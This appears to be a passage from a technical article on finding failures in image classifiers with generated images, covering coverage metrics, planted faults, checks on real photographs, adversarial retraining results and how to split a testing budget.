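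Recall can also be too high, because one generated image can be counted as a match for many real ones. *CADMA* draws a ball around each real image. If ten photographs of people in hats lie close together, a single generated face in a hat may fall inside all ten balls, and an ordinary coverage score would count all ten as covered. *CADMA* pairs each generated image with at most one real image and counts the pairs, so it would count only one of the ten. In four tests where the right answer was known, recall was off by 0.213 on average, *CADMA*'s score by 0.027, and a score from *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) by 0.035.

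*Position* (Räisä et al., 2025) found that every measure of fidelity or diversity it examined failed many simple checks. These scores can help a tester choose between two generators measured in the same way, but they don't show whether a generator draws hats. To check this, the tester can generate 1,000 faces and count the hats.

### What neuron coverage counts

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that the tests activate. It adapts a measure from software testing, the share of a program that the tests run. Dola and colleagues describe several refinements. K-multisection coverage divides the range of values that each neuron had on the training data into $k$ intervals and counts the intervals that the test images reach. Neuron boundary coverage takes the two regions outside each neuron's range, one above and one below, and measures the share of these regions that the test images reach.

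None of these measures counts kinds of failure. Suppose a classifier fails on pale people in hats. If the test set already contains pale faces and faces in hats, a pale face in a hat may activate no new neuron, so it adds nothing to the score. Counting pairs of neurons might detect the combination, but the number of pairs is large even for a small classifier (1,326 pairs for 52 neurons). Boundary coverage favours images unlike the training data, which could show a person in a face mask or just a meaningless smear.

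The evidence that higher coverage leads to useful failures is weak. In one of Dola and colleagues' comparisons, 100 digits accepted by their VAE activated 24 of 52 neurons, and 100 rejected digits activated 23. These digits came from DLFuzz, whose digits people can usually read, so the similar scores may be reasonable. It is more worrying that DeepXplore's invalid digits increased coverage. Neither comparison tests whether higher coverage among valid images is associated with more kinds of failure.

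### Four planted faults

Luo and colleagues tested their method on classifiers with one planted bias each. An invented example with four faults shows how the limits on range, search and labels combine. Suppose the female/male classifier is always right, except that it outputs "male" for women who wear glasses, women with both pale skin and a hat, women in face masks, and women whose photographs contain a certain faint pattern of noise.

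| Method | Glasses | Pale skin and a hat | Face mask | Fine noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation generator or projected gradient descent | No, the bound is too tight | No, the bound is too tight | No, the bound is too tight | Yes |
| Latent search from random vectors | Yes, but other features change too | Perhaps, since it needs both at once | Only if the GAN can draw masks | Only with added pixel noise |
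| Attribute values, one at a time | Yes | Only on faces that already have one of the two | No, there is no label | No |
| Attribute values, several at once | Yes | Yes, if the search works and both are on the list | No, there is no label | No |
| Feature blending | Causes errors, but may hide the reason | Causes errors, but may hide the reason | No, there is no label | Perhaps, without identifying it |
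| Text-based editing in StyleGAN | Yes | Yes, if the tester lists both | Only if the tester lists it and the GAN can draw it | No |
| Discovered directions | Probably | Only if one direction changes both | Only if the GAN can draw masks | No |
| Diffusion model with a prompt | Yes | Yes, if the prompt includes both | Yes, if the prompt includes it | Unlikely |

A perturbation generator could succeed on every photograph of a woman and still find only one of the four faults. A search over a glasses value could also succeed every time and find only one. A set of varied prompts could find three, although its success rate would be much lower because most of the prompts would cause no error.

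Random sampling can easily miss the combination of pale skin and a hat. If 4% of generated women are pale, 5% wear hats and the two are independent, only one in 500 has both, and a random sample of 500 faces has a 37% chance of including none. Adding a hat to every face would cause errors on the 4% that are already pale, but a tester might dismiss such a low error rate without noticing that all the misclassified faces are pale. Luo and colleagues' AttGAN could not add the hat, because they trained it on 15 of CelebA's labels, which included pale skin but not hats.

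Gowal and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits shows how much a directed search can help with rare cases. They trained a StyleGAN on digits that were 99.9% red, with a few green and blue ones, and used it to recolour a simple classifier's training digits. With random recolouring, the classifier correctly labelled 53.56% of test digits from a set split evenly among the colours. When a gradient search chose the colours that the classifier found hardest, accuracy was 85.00%. With a StyleGAN trained on equal numbers of each colour, random recolouring gave 88.55% and the search 85.07%. The search therefore made up for the rarity of green and blue, but it could not have done so if the generator had been unable to produce those colours.

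Finding the face mask failure requires a generator that can draw masks and a tester who thinks to try them. Attacks commonly keep only images that the classifier got right beforehand. That filter would hide this failure, because the classifier gets every masked woman wrong from the start and all those images would be discarded. Masks also hide half the face, so people may disagree about the label.

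### Whether the failures occur on real photographs

The planted faults are real by definition, but a fault found on generated images might not occur on real ones. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) tested this in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, using the diffusion model Imagen instead of a GAN. They generated images of one class, used a captioning model to describe the ones an ImageNet classifier got wrong, and used the descriptions as new prompts to see whether errors became more common.

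For flies, adding "it is on a flower" to the description raised the share of generated images labelled "bee" from 0.0014% to 0.72%. For crayfish, adding "it is in a net" raised the share labelled "chainlink fence" from 0.00047% to 1.73%. Wiles and colleagues then classified 30 photographs from Google Images for each description. Flies labelled as bees rose from zero to two, and crayfish labelled as fences from zero to four. If flowers made no difference, both fly errors would still come from the flower photographs about 25% of the time, and if nets made no difference, all four crayfish errors would come from the net photographs about 6% of the time. The effects are in the same direction as in the generated images, but 30 photographs per description are too few to measure their size.

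Failure rates on generated images can greatly underestimate failure rates on real photographs. The classifier got 0.48% of the plain generated flies wrong, compared with 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set. For Persian cats, the figures were 0.11% and 16%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical images than photographers do. The search also found that a green background made errors on cats more common, with a total failure rate of 0.64%, but it missed cats walking in snow, which had a rate of 8.15%.

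Generated images can expose a real failure but suggest the wrong cause. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for plates in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier labelled only 2% of them correctly. The classifier failed mainly because the plates were empty, whereas ImageNet's plates usually hold food. The researchers then used ImageNet's own photographs to teach Stable Diffusion a new word for each class. On images generated with these words, the classifier's accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates in the grass and 6% for empty plates. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, to check that emptiness was the cause.

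The most careful physical test used computer graphics rather than a trained generator. *3DB* (2021) rendered objects in a model of a real room and chose, for each object, five scenes that a classifier got right and five that it got wrong. It then recreated the scenes in the real room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Because it had got half the chosen renderings right, agreement would have been 50% if its results on renderings and photographs were unrelated. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, perhaps because their surfaces are hard to model.

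None of these studies used faces edited by a GAN, so how often such failures occur on real faces is still unknown. More attractive generated images aren't necessarily closer to real ones. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), classifiers trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a fairly old model, labelled 45.5% of real test images correctly, while those trained only on images from the newer Qwen model labelled 9.9% correctly. A classifier trained on ImageNet reached 73.0%. The Qwen-trained classifier scored 97.9% on images from its own generator, so it had learnt its training data well, but that data differed too much from real photographs.

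### Retraining as indirect evidence

If a method finds weaknesses that also matter on real photographs, training on its images should improve test accuracy on those photographs. Gowal and colleagues tried this on CelebA with adversarial mixing, their name for the search over fine style settings. Accuracy at recognising smiles rose from 90.22% to 92.29%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. Random changes to the same settings gave 90.36%, so most of the gain came from searching for hard cases. Adversarial mixing also improved accuracy on the other three attributes they tested, by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Adversarial training on pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255 raised accuracy on smiles to 91.11% but lowered it on the other three.

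In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) let the search change StyleGAN's coarse layers, its fine layers and the random inputs that control small details. To avoid unrealistic images, they trained only on those that fooled the classifier within ten steps. Accuracy on real test photographs rose from 95.7% to 96.2% for a female/male classifier and from 88.9% to 89.5% for a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms. A classifier of cars and cats also improved on photographs from a different collection, from 91.4% to 92.0%. These gains are small, and the paper gives no range over repeated training runs, but accuracy rose in all three tests.

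Training on images from a less careful method can make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on Song and colleagues' examples, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on digits, house numbers and faces, which they attribute to poor image quality. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since about one in eight of Song and colleagues' digits failed the human check. By comparison, people confirmed the labels of 99.2% of Poursaeed and colleagues' images.

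Their tests of scene classifiers against several attacks are direct evidence that different methods find different errors. Each row of the table shows a classifier trained against one kind of change, and each column its accuracy under another:

| Trained against | Unaltered | StyleGAN changes | Projected gradient descent | Shifted pixels | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN changes | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% |
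| Projected gradient descent | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% |
| Shifted pixels | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% |

Apart from unaltered images, each classifier was most accurate on the attack it had trained on. Training on StyleGAN changes also helped against the other attacks, probably because those changes affect colour, shape and fine detail together, but that classifier's accuracy under projected gradient descent was still only 39.4%. A tester who declared a classifier repaired after testing it against only one of these attacks would have been wrong.

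### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that checking one image from method $m$ costs $c_m$ and reveals fault $k$ with probability $p_{mk}$, and that finding the fault is worth $v_k$ to the tester. If the images are independent, then after $n_j$ images from each method $j$, one more image from method $m$ adds on average

$$\sum_k v_k\, p_{mk} \prod_j (1-p_{jk})^{n_j}$$

The product is the probability that no image so far has revealed fault $k$. The tester should next use the method with the largest value of this sum divided by $c_m$. A method that keeps finding the glasses fault soon adds almost nothing, even if its success rate is high.

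The probabilities are unknown, but the tester can estimate how likely each method is to find a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard one in statistics, uses the kinds that have appeared only once in all the results so far. The tester counts how many of these each method found and divides by the number of that method's images that people have checked. If every kind of failure is equally valuable to find, dividing again by the cost per image gives the expected number of new kinds per unit of cost.

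For example, suppose the tester has checked 200 images from an attribute search, at one minute each, and one kind of failure has appeared only once. The tester will find about 0.005 new kinds in the next minute of searching this way. Suppose the tester has also checked 20 images from a diffusion model, at three minutes each, and three kinds have appeared only once. That gives 0.05 new kinds per minute, so the diffusion model is the better choice even though each image takes three times as long. The estimate assumes that images are roughly independent, so the tester should start each search from a different face.

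It also can't predict what an untried method would find, so the tester should start with a short trial of methods that have different limits. A search over several attributes at once, a set of diffusion prompts and a few runs of projected gradient descent would be enough to find the four planted faults, if the tester thought of masks.

The tester should spend part of the budget on real photographs of whatever seems to cause the errors. If a fault affects a share $r$ of such photographs, the tester needs about $3/r$ of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To look for a fault that affects one in ten photographs of women in hats, for example, the tester needs about 30 of them, and as many similar photographs without hats for comparison. If the classifier gets all of them right, the fault is probably rarer than one in ten, and the tester can look into a more common one first.
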